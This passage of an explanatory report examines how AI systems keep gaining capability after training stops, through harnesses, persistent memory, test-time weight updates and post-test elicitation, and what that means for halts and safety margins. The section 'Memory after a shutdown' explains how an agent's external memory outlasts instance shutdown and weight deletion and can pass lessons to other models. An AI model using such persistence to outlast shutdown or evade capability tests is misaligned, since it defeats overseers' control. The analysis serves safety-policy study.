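Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes, and scores rose early and then levelled off. In the second, the software kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and one bad change made later progress harder. Both versions finished with lower scores than the full system, which supports the idea that better programming agents are also better at improving programming agents. The agents could not change the rules for selecting parents and keeping the archive.

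The improved harness also worked with other models. On SWE-bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent and o3-mini's from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues expected the frozen model to limit how far this can go. Each SWE-bench run also took about two weeks. Later work has tried to loosen other limits. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the improvement procedure part of the program the agent can edit, so the agent can improve that procedure too. Cheng and colleagues also mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents.

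In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether such gains keep adding up. They used three methods to improve the harness of a GPT-5.5 agent on hard command-line tasks, tested the results on a larger set that included new tasks, and then ran a second round of improvement on the larger set.

| Method | Original tasks, after round 1 | Larger set, before round 2 | Larger set, after round 2 |
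|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

All three methods helped on the tasks used for practice. On the larger set, GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, did slightly worse than the unchanged agent. It had expanded the prompt from 5 lines to 103, adding lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness, which edits the harness code, did well on the larger set at first but did worse in its second round. Only RELAI-VCL, which rejects any change that breaks something the agent could already do, stayed ahead throughout.

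Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi's own company makes RELAI-VCL, and the test was small. The percentages fit a larger set of only 22 tasks with two attempts each. If that is right, the method's second-round gain was two extra successes out of 44 attempts. The warning about overfitting is more convincing than the ranking, because GEPA's prompt visibly filled up with details of the practice tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

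The two harnesses that gave Astra such different scores on ARC-AGI-3 both supplied the information needed to solve each game. With the standard harness, the model had to rely on its own notes. The second, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, kept the model's private reasoning and compacted long conversations.

An earlier experiment suggests why this mattered so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output tokens.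 OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness removed information they had been trained to use.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
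| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The comparison does not separate the effect of retained reasoning from the effect of compaction.

Astra's weights must also have contributed a great deal to the result, because Sol had the same two settings and reached only 38.3 per cent, although on the public games. The Next Web points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which mixes a change of model with a change of harness. The scores do not show a system building up skill over months, since the retained reasoning mainly helped Astra keep track of the game it was playing. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real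 world, and does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

A third harness let Astra write and run programs in a protected environment. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a route finder, then added a program for combat and another for patrols that moved, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen. If a harness keeps such programs, a later instance can use them without inventing them again.

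### Memory after a shutdown

The memory service that Tablan and colleagues tested runs on its own server, and the agents that use it store nothing themselves. Ending every instance, or even deleting the model's weights, would therefore leave all the lessons in place. The transfer experiment shows that another model could then use some of them. Mistral Large is an open-weight model, so lessons from a closed model that its developer had withdrawn could remain useful on hardware the developer doesn't control. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improved harness can also move to another model.

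Transferring memory between models doesn't always work. Tablan and colleagues cite a study, *MemCollab*, in which giving a model another model's memory lowered its score below what it got with no memory. A memory store also carries over only what has been written down, which usually covers much less than the model could do.

A company that shuts down a system with a memory can lock the memory, as Tablan and colleagues did for their transfer test, so that models can read old lessons but not add new ones. This stops learning through memory while the system stays in use. The company can also restore an earlier copy of the memory. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that changes to prompts, memory and tools are usually easier to reverse than changes to weights. A third option is to erase the memory, but this also destroys useful corrections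 and evidence that investigators may need.

Deleting a single bad lesson may not fully erase it. The service in the bank experiment merges duplicates and derives new lessons from groups of old ones, so another entry may still contain the deleted lesson's content. Restoring a copy from before the lesson was written is safer, if the company kept one. An order to delete a model's weights that doesn't also cover its memory leaves those lessons available to whichever model the company runs next.

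## Systems that change their weights while in use

In the systems described so far, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, and anything new goes into the context, the notes or the harness. Other systems update weights during normal operation, so halting the training also changes how they run. The part that changes ranges from a small matrix that lasts for one text to a whole model that a company retrains on its users' behaviour.

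### A layer that trains on every token

In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) built a network layer that contains a small model. Attention takes a lot of compute on long texts, and recurrent layers lose detail. Sun and colleagues wanted fixed-size storage that could hold more, and they noted that training already compresses enormous amounts of text into weights. Their test-time training (TTT) layer therefore stores its state as the small model's weight matrix, W, and trains W on each new token.

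The rest of the network has ordinary weights, which stay fixed after training. They turn each token into a key k, a label v and a query q. The small model takes one step towards predicting the label from the key, and then the layer applies it to the query:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η × gradient of (W_{t−1} × k_t − v_t)²

output_t = W_t × q_t

Let W be a single number that starts at 0, with a learning rate η of 0.1.

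1. The first token has key 1, label 3 and query 1. The small model predicts 0 × 1 = 0, so the gradient is 2 × (0 − 3) × 1 = −6 and W rises to 0.6. The output is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.
2. The second token has key 2, label 4 and query 3. The prediction is now 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, the gradient is 2 × (1.2 − 4) × 2 = −11.2, and W rises to 1.72. The output is 1.72 × 3 = 5.16.

The first token affects the second output only through the weights W. The labels come from the text itself, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Each new text starts from the same initial W.

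Sun and colleagues call this per-token training the inner loop. The outer loop is ordinary training, which sets the weights that produce the keys, labels and queries. A developer can end the outer loop and keep using the model, but the inner loop runs whenever the model is used. If TTT layers replace all the attention in a transformer, freezing W prevents the network from using earlier tokens, because nothing else carries information from one token to the next.

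A milder restriction also worsens the model's predictions. Sun and colleagues trained one version of a small network that computed every gradient from the initial W, and another that switched to the updated W after every 16 tokens. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, was 14.05 in the first version and 12.35 in the second.

In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, TTT layers kept making better predictions as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba, a recurrent design, stopped improving after 16,000. But the more powerful versions were slow on real hardware. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) applies TTT layers to video.

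### The same numbers as weights or as activations

Suppose the layer in the example computes its second gradient from the initial W of 0 instead of 0.6. The gradient is then 2 × (0 − 4) × 2 = −16, W rises from 0.6 to 2.2, and the output is 2.2 × 3 = 6.6. Linear attention, the simplified attention that can imitate gradient descent, reaches the same number (after scaling by 0.2) without computing W:

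0.2 × (3 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6.6

Sun and colleagues proved that this holds in general. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) had already traced linear attention to work from the early 1990s, in which a "slow" network learned to write the weights of a "fast" one. The slow weights stay fixed after training, while the fast weights change with every input. An engineer can therefore describe the same linear-attention model, with the same outputs, either as a frozen network with some stored activations or as a network that reprograms part of itself at every token.

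Sun and colleagues call W "merely a hidden state, not a parameter", although gradient descent updates it. A rule against changing weights in use would cover this model if W counts as weights, but not if it counts as a hidden state. A better test is how long a change lasts and how many users it reaches. The fast weights of a linear-attention layer and the cached activations of a standard one both belong to a single instance, and both normally disappear with its context.

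For a similar reason, *ATLAS* (2025) calls this kind of update "test time memorization". Typically, no skill carries over to a new context once the software clears the memory. But a developer could save W after one session and load it before the next. The layer would then learn across sessions without any change to its design, so a rule would have to cover what the software saves as well as what the network computes.

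Schlag and colleagues point out that a fast-weight memory whose keys have 64 dimensions can hold at most 64 associations without interference. Entries are also hard to correct, because the memory adds each new value to the old one. If it stores the value 5 under a key of 1 and later adds 8 under the same key, it returns 13. Schlag and colleagues replaced plain addition with the delta rule, which looks up the old value and adds only a fraction β of the difference between the new value and the old one. With β = 1 the memory returns 8, and with β = 0.5 it returns 6.5. The network computes β for each token, and so sets its own learning rate.

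### Titans and Nested Learning

Google researchers developed the idea further in a family of models called Titans (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), which combine three kinds of storage. Attention over a limited window serves as short-term memory, a small network that keeps training during use serves as long-term memory, and fixed parameters hold knowledge about the task.

The long-term memory changes most when the input is surprising, which they measure by the size of the gradient. But an important passage may follow a surprising word without being surprising itself, so part of each update carries over to the next token:

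S_t = r_t × S_{t−1} − η_t × gradient

W_t = W_{t−1} + S_t

If one token moves W by 0.6 and r is 0.5, the next token moves W by another 0.3 even if that token's gradient is zero. The network sets r and η separately for each token, and a decay term gradually removes old content. "Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time" reports that Titans can handle contexts of more than 2 million tokens.

The code for Titans was unpublished when *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt the design on a small scale. On a film-recommendation test, a version with the memory scored 0.437 and one with attention alone scored 0.342, on a scale where 1 means the right film always comes first. BERT4Rec, an older model without this kind of memory, scored 0.445. The memory mainly made up for the performance Titans loses by cutting its input into short chunks.

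Di Nepi and colleagues also tested whether the memory could keep learning by itself. They froze the rest of the network and updated only the memory weights on a collection of news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly fell with further passes. They suspect the frozen part kept producing keys and values in a form that no longer suited the changed memory. Their models were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about large ones. But it suggests that an updating memory can help a network use the text it is processing without making the network better over time.

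Google's next design, Hope, is meant to produce lasting improvement. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which introduces it, describes a standard transformer as having parts at two extremes: attention takes in every new token immediately, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. The paper compares such a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness and the last few moments but can't form new long-term memories. Hope adds blocks that update at rates between these extremes. One block might change every 16 tokens, another every few thousand and a third every million, so that fast blocks adapt quickly and slow ones retain what they learn for longer.

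The blocks of such a model update at different rates, so stopping its training means choosing which blocks to freeze. Freezing only the slowest would prevent most lasting learning, but the model could still follow a long document. Freezing the faster ones too would remove part of its working memory. *Nested Learning* argues for models with no separate training and test phases. It also reports that knowledge lost from one block can be partly recovered from others, so erasing a single block may not remove what the model learned from a given user.

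*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes Hope as a proof of concept. In its designers' own tests, Hope did better than a standard transformer at language modelling and common-sense reasoning, and made better use of long contexts than Titans, TTT layers and Mamba2.

### Training for one task, then resetting

A developer can also fine-tune an ordinary model on the task at hand, use it, and discard the change. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues did this in 2024 with the first version of ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. For each puzzle, their software created training examples by using each pair in turn as the question, and made more by flipping and rotating the grids. It then trained an adapter on these examples, answered the real question, and started the next puzzle from the original weights.

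After training on the examples supplied with each puzzle, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 53 per cent of the public validation puzzles in ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. This was a strong result at the time. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, the model scored 50.5 per cent when the ten examples for each task were only placed in its context, and 57.8 per cent when it was trained on them. Turning the updates off would have lowered accuracy on that test by about seven points. It would have been easy to do, since the original model remained intact and the software only had to skip the training step.

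SEAL, which Akyürek and colleagues published in 2025, lets a model write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes out its implications, and the software fine-tunes the model on this text. The researchers then test the model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. A second loop uses reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of writing that led to better answers.

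Fine-tuning the model on a passage alone raised its score on questions about that passage from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. Adding the model's own notes to the training data raised the score to 39.7 per cent, and using reinforcement learning to improve the notes raised it to 47.0 per cent. A developer could stop the reinforcement learning and continue the fine-tuning. The model would no longer get better at writing notes, but it would still absorb new passages into its weights.

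As the model took in more passages and kept the resulting weight changes, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Behrouz and Mirrokni call this catastrophic forgetting and describe it as a common result of continually updating a model on new data. Freezing such a system stops new learning but also protects what it has already learned, so the frozen version may be better for a user who mostly needs the old material.

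### Retraining a product on its users' choices

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. In September 2025 Cursor's makers said that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and that they trained it on how programmers responded to its suggestions. The model gets a reward when a programmer accepts a suggestion and a penalty when the programmer rejects it, so it can also learn when to suggest nothing.

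This method works best with responses to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release new checkpoints often. Deploying one and collecting enough data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

Each copy of Tab is an ordinary frozen model while it computes a suggestion. Training takes place on other machines, and the product changes when the company swaps the checkpoint. Cursor could stop the updates and keep the feature running at its present quality, although the suggestions would gradually fall behind new programming libraries and habits. Unless the company also stopped recording responses, the freeze would merely delay the learning, because it could train on the stored data later. (Responses to an old checkpoint are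 less useful for this method, but they don't become worthless.)

### Context compared with weight updates

If a system can learn either through its context or through its weights, how much does it lose when someone forbids weight updates? Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two under the same conditions, using Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They took 109 tasks from four existing benchmarks and grouped them so that the tasks in each group shared an environment:

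- 22 repairs to xarray, a Python library, from SWE-bench Verified;
- 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps;
- 22 measurements in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory;
- 44 faulty queries to one financial database, from BIRD-Critic.

The tasks arrived one at a time, in five different random orders. The model made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards the score. Afterwards it could learn from those attempts and practise the same task. A good score therefore required learning something on earlier tasks that helped with later ones.

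For learning through context, the software replayed complete past attempts to the model. The most successful version kept one successful attempt per task until the space ran out. For learning through weights, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained an adapter in one of two ways. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above its group's average, and less likely if it scored below. In SDPO, the model produces probabilities with a successful attempt or some feedback in its context, then learns to match them without that help.

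| What changes | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, by SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, by GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and weights, by SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and weights, by GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

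Context alone added 20.6 points, GRPO alone added 8.2, and the two together added 22.8. A ban on weight updates would have lowered the best system's score by only 2.2 points, which is not much larger than the uncertainty in the averages. GRPO made a larger difference when the context was less selective, because the software also saved failed attempts and stopped adding material once the context was full. It then added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

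The ranking of weight updates and context could change in other settings. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested one fairly small model on short sequences of tasks. They cite CLaaS, another 2026 system, whose developers found that weight updates worked better than context for following instructions in an adversarial setting. Weight updates may also work better when a system has far more experience than fits into its context.

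With past attempts in its context, the model spent less time looking up things it had already seen, but it also skipped checks that the new task required. On the last database task in one of the task orders, it submitted all 16 answers without running any queries, and all were wrong. In an AppWorld task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. One attempt asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted without checking. After GRPO training, the model asked for the correct $29.75 in the corresponding attempt and read the requests back before it finished. On this task, 10 of 16 attempts succeeded with context alone, and all 16 succeeded with both context and GRPO training.

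SDPO helped in some environments and hurt in others. In AppWorld, it lowered the score by almost 13 points when it was the only form of learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that a teacher that has already seen the solution may train the model to skip exploration it still needs.

They also retested eight finished agents, two from each environment, on tasks the agents had already met, after removing either the adapter or the saved attempts. On the xarray repairs, one agent solved 43.8 per cent with both parts, 32.1 per cent with only the adapter and 23.6 per cent with only the saved attempts. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as a slower but more stable way to consolidate gains than changes to the harness, and here the adapter kept a good part of the benefit without the saved attempts. In AppWorld, though, both agents did worse with only the adapter than the untouched model did,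 because they had learned to act with their old attempts in view.

These tests show what happens when someone deletes an adapter, which is more drastic than freezing it. Freezing preserves the adapter's past gains and only prevents new ones. Measuring that smaller loss would require stopping the updates halfway through a sequence and comparing performance on the rest of the sequence with a run in which the updates continued. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not run this comparison.

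### Undoing what one user taught the system

When each user or customer has a separate adapter, a company can remove the adapter and get back the exact original model, because the shared weights never changed. Returning to last month's version requires a saved copy of last month's adapter. The AppWorld result suggests that the company should restore the matching notes and context too.

Changes to shared weights are much harder to remove, because later updates depend on earlier ones. In the two-token example, the first token raised W from 0 to 0.6 and the second raised it to 1.72. Subtracting the first token's 0.6 leaves 1.12, but the second token alone would have raised W from 0 to 1.6. The results differ because the first token also changed the second token's gradient. Exact subtraction works only in the version that computes every gradient from the initial W, where W ends at 2.2 and subtracting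 0.6 gives 1.6.

A product like Tab has the same problem on a far larger scale. Its developer can remove one person's influence by returning everyone to an earlier checkpoint, but this also discards what the model has learned from all other users since then. To remove only that person's influence exactly, the developer would have to retrain without their data from a checkpoint that predates it.

### Which deployed models do this

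Fast weights are already in wide use. Alibaba used a version of the delta rule in three of every four layers of Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model released in September 2025, and kept the design for Qwen3.5. The model that Mirtaheri and colleagues used as their frozen baseline therefore rewrites small matrices at every token. People don't normally call this training, because the matrices last no longer than the context.

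Lasting updates during use are less common, though Cursor frequently retrains Tab on users' behaviour. Mirtaheri and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that developers still apply reinforcement learning and self-distillation mainly before deployment. The systems they list that keep updating their weights after deployment come from research papers.

A closed assistant's behaviour alone does not show whether its weights change during use. If it remembers that a user prefers aisle seats, the preference may be in a personal adapter or in a text file that the harness copies into the context, and both could produce the same reply. Companies call either one "memory", so users have to rely on the developer to disclose whether the weights change.

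## How much capability has moved after training stopped

The gains from better contexts, larger budgets and new harnesses are measured in percentage points on particular tests, which makes them hard to compare. Ten points on a mathematics exam may be worth more or less than ten points on a set of customer-service tasks. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, which is how much more computation a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement.

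### The compute-equivalent gain

They called their unit the compute-equivalent gain and calculated it in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

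The gain is easiest to estimate when a small model with the enhancement beats a large one without it. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with some worked examples in its context outperformed the 175-billion-parameter version with none. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so their training computation was proportional to their size. Adding the examples therefore helped more than multiplying the training computation by 175 / 6.7, or about 26.

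In other cases Davidson and colleagues had to interpolate. One technique improved a network that checks mathematical solutions by training it on human judgements of each step instead of on the final answer alone. This raised the score by 8 points. Without the technique, a model with about 200 times the training computation scored 20 points higher than the smaller model. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, the technique's gain is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

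They ran no experiments of their own and took their data from published papers. They sorted the enhancements into five kinds:

- tools, such as a web browser or a calculator;
- prompting, such as adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning;
- scaffolding, meaning programs that organise the model's work and pass information between its copies;
- solution choice, in which the system produces several answers and selects one;
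- data, meaning more or better material for fine-tuning.

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI, which took part in the study, published a summary under the same title that gives the range as 5 to 20 near its beginning and 5 to 30 further down, so the upper end is only approximate.

### Gains that need no change of weights

Davidson and colleagues counted anything done after the initial training as an enhancement, including fine-tuning, which a strict halt to training would rule out. Their estimates of one-time costs can be used to separate the enhancements that such a halt would rule out from those it would allow.

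| Enhancement | Training needed | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of the original | Cost per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | None | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | 0 | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | None | Over 9 on many tests | 0 | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | None | Over 10 on a programming test | 0 | About 80 times |
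| Toolformer, which uses a calculator, search engine and other tools | Fine-tuning | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, which uses a browser | Fine-tuning | About 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Fine-tuning of the checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
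| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | Fine-tuning | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Only the methods in the first three rows would still be available under a strict halt. Their gains are similar in size to the others, but the user pays for them with every request. Fine-tuning mostly has a small one-time cost and doesn't change the cost of each use. A halt to training would therefore make improvements more expensive to use, especially in a product with millions of users. The added expense would matter less to someone who needs only one success.

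The checker can be trained while the model that writes the solutions stays frozen, so only a ban on all training would rule out the checker.

A halt that covered only large training runs would not affect anything in the table. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so fine-tuning at 0.01 per cent of that would cost about $5,000. They point out that a government could find frontier training runs by monitoring access to large numbers of chips, but would miss work on this smaller scale.

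### GPT-4 with further training and with a better harness

In 2024, METR, an evaluation organisation formerly called ARC Evals, compared further training with outside elicitation on the same family of models. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small website and answering difficult science questions. The raw GPT-4 that came out of pretraining completed 5 per cent of the tasks in a simple harness that could execute commands. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30 per cent in the same harness.

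The evaluators then kept that version and improved the harness. They switched to OpenAI's tool-calling format and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at each step and a second network chose one. The score rose to 38 per cent. The last two scores each have a margin of about 6 points either way, and the difference between them is not statistically significant.

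Even those 8 points depended partly on training. The model that proposed actions stayed frozen, but the evaluators had fine-tuned the copy of GPT-4 that chose between them on 8,947 human ratings.

On these figures, when a developer stops training matters a great deal. If OpenAI had stopped right after pretraining, its model could have done almost none of the tasks in that harness, even though most of the expensive training was finished. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the evaluators spent only a day or two finding prompts for the raw model. They also had to fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's public service, so a team with the weights might have gained more than 8 points. They expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

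This result and the estimates of Davidson and colleagues both describe an earlier generation of AI. Developers now train models to reason at length and use tools, so a new model's weights already contain much of what a prompt or harness added in 2023. The GPT-4 agents had also stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, far fewer than recent models can use.

More recent comparisons still show large gains with the weights held fixed, as when two ways of handling GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and history were tested on ARC-AGI-3. But these comparisons are between two settings, so they give only indirect evidence of how fast a frozen model improves over time. Measuring that would require testing the same weights every few months with the best harness then available, at the same cost per task.

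### From a multiple to years of progress

A compute-equivalent gain can be converted into time with an assumption about how fast the field moves. Suppose the computation used for the largest training runs grows 5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it 3 times as effective every year. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows 15-fold a year. A gain of g is worth

years of progress = ln g / ln 15

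A gain of 5 corresponds to 0.6 years, and a gain of 20 to 1.1 years. The three techniques in the table that don't change the weights have gains of 9, 10 and 26, which correspond to 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2 years. On the two tests where worked examples gave a gain of only 2, that gain corresponds to about three months.

The number of years of progress a gain represents depends on the assumed pace. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), computation and algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 a year, for a total of 9-fold. At that pace, a 5- to 20-fold gain equals 0.7 to 1.4 years of progress.

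The AI Security Institute's cyber tests gave a similar figure, with 20 times the tokens improving performance about as much as a year of new models did. The agreement is encouraging, but it concerns one model in one field, and the institute compared token budgets, while Davidson and colleagues compared techniques.

More training computation tends to help across many tasks, but gains made after training can be limited to a few, as when a calculator helps a model with arithmetic. Toolformer gained a factor of over 20 on some tests but nothing on translation, even though it had a translation tool. A frozen model could therefore gain a year's worth of progress in programming and none in medicine.

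The calculation is also misleading when extra training barely helps. Suppose ten times the training computation adds 1 point on some test, and a new prompt adds 3 points. The prompt's compute-equivalent gain is then 10³, or 1,000, which would be worth two and a half years, although users would notice little difference. Davidson and colleagues add that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique looks best. They also think they overestimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning, because Google had trained the largest model in the comparison on too little text for its size. They found smaller gains in data from other models.

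Multiplying the gains from the three fixed-weight techniques counts the same improvement more than once, because LATS already uses worked examples and written reasoning. The product is at least 26 × 9 × 10 = 2,340, equivalent to almost three years, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much lower. They had too little data to measure this, and did not know whether there is a ceiling.

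Some techniques seem to give a one-time gain. For example, once a system generates many answers and picks the most common one, there may not be a much better way to choose without new information. Other techniques have kept improving, and agent harnesses in particular have changed a great deal since 2023. Larger models also tend to benefit more from a given technique, and some techniques don't work below a certain model size. This suggests that a long halt in training would slow even the improvements that need no training, because part of their gains came from applying them to increasingly large models.

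### How an unchanged model gets worse

People sometimes complain that a model has got worse even though its developer has not changed the weights, and they can be right. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September, and none of them involved new training.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer contexts. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another fault, on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so an answer to an English question might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters. A third fault, in the compiler that translates code for the chips, sometimes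 made the software drop the most probable token before choosing one. Anthropic's tests missed the decline at first, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

These faults qualify the idea that a frozen model is a fixed function. Fixed weights determine the right probabilities for each context, but users get the probabilities that the serving software computes. A new chip, a faster approximation or a compressed copy of the weights can change the answers.

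A new harness can also lower performance. ARC Evals tried the same GPT-4 model in two publicly available harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than ARC Evals' own simple harness. Meta Harness also made a GPT-5.5 agent worse in its second round of changes. That test was small, but a company that updates its harness every week has many chances to make a harmful change without noticing.

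Even with perfect software, a frozen model's knowledge goes out of date. It still recommends the programming library that was current when its training data ended, and it may not know that a law has changed. Suppose 30 per cent of users' questions depend on facts that change, and half of those facts change every two years. A model that answered everything correctly at the start would be right about 91 per cent of the time after one year and 85 per cent after two. Its score on a fixed test from the first year would not fall, so the developer would have to write new questions to measure the decline.

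Web search can repair much of this damage if the model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. Cutting off a frozen system's internet access to make it safer therefore has another drawback, which grows as the system's knowledge ages. Skill at reasoning or programming does not age in the same way, so a system with outdated knowledge may still be dangerous at tasks that rely on those skills.

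### Safety margins for improvements after a test

If people can make a model more capable after its developer has tested it, the model may pass a safety test today and fail the same test next year. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best available enhancements, treating the result as a lower limit on the model's capability, and leaving a margin for later gains. They also suggested that developers monitor how customers use a model and restrict risky enhancements as they appear.

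The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) had quantified such precautions. Anthropic set its tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected a model to become dangerous. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A model counted as dangerous if it could be made dangerous with techniques costing less than 1 per cent as much as its training. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed cost less than that.

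At 15-fold progress a year, a safety margin of 6 equals about eight months of progress. It would cover a later gain of 5 but not one of 20. The margin also had to allow for training between tests. A model that narrowly passed could gain a factor of 4 from training before its next scheduled test, which would leave only a factor of 1.5 for new prompts or tools. If training stopped right after the test, the whole factor of 6 would be available for them. Stopping training therefore makes a safety margin last longer, because better elicitation is then the main thing that uses it up.

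Under the policy, if a released model also turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses were dangerous. Anthropic expected to withdraw models only rarely, because of the margin.

Applying these rules proved difficult. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under them (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish a sixfold margin, and it could not confidently predict one with its methods. Some tests also omitted basic elicitation, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that there was little risk it had seriously underestimated its models. But Davidson and colleagues had estimated a roughly ninefold gain from step-by-step reasoning on some tests, so omitting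 it could, at worst, use up a sixfold margin by itself.

Anthropic then removed both the sixfold margin and the 1 per cent rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required a new comprehensive assessment, even for an existing model, after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation, up from three. Anthropic explained that quarterly deadlines had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and that the science was too immature for it to set the size of the margin. It measured fine-tuning and elicitation improvements in months because it had no way to add up their effects. It also left some unspecified headroom in case someone stole a model and improved it, and made informal forecasts of how far scores might rise before the next test.

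The third version, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this system. The July edition sets no numerical margin or separate interval for later elicitation. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. Anthropic therefore keeps reviewing an old model for as long as it is publicly deployed, whether or not anyone has trained it further.

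Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A much better harness for an old model would not clearly trigger this requirement. A separate rule applies when Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, and that rule could cover a discovery about existing weights.

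Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the new reports because the reports explain the reasons for continuing and cover some internal models. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. Outsiders therefore depend on the company to decide how hard to look for gains after training when it retests an old model.

### What a general halt to training would leave running

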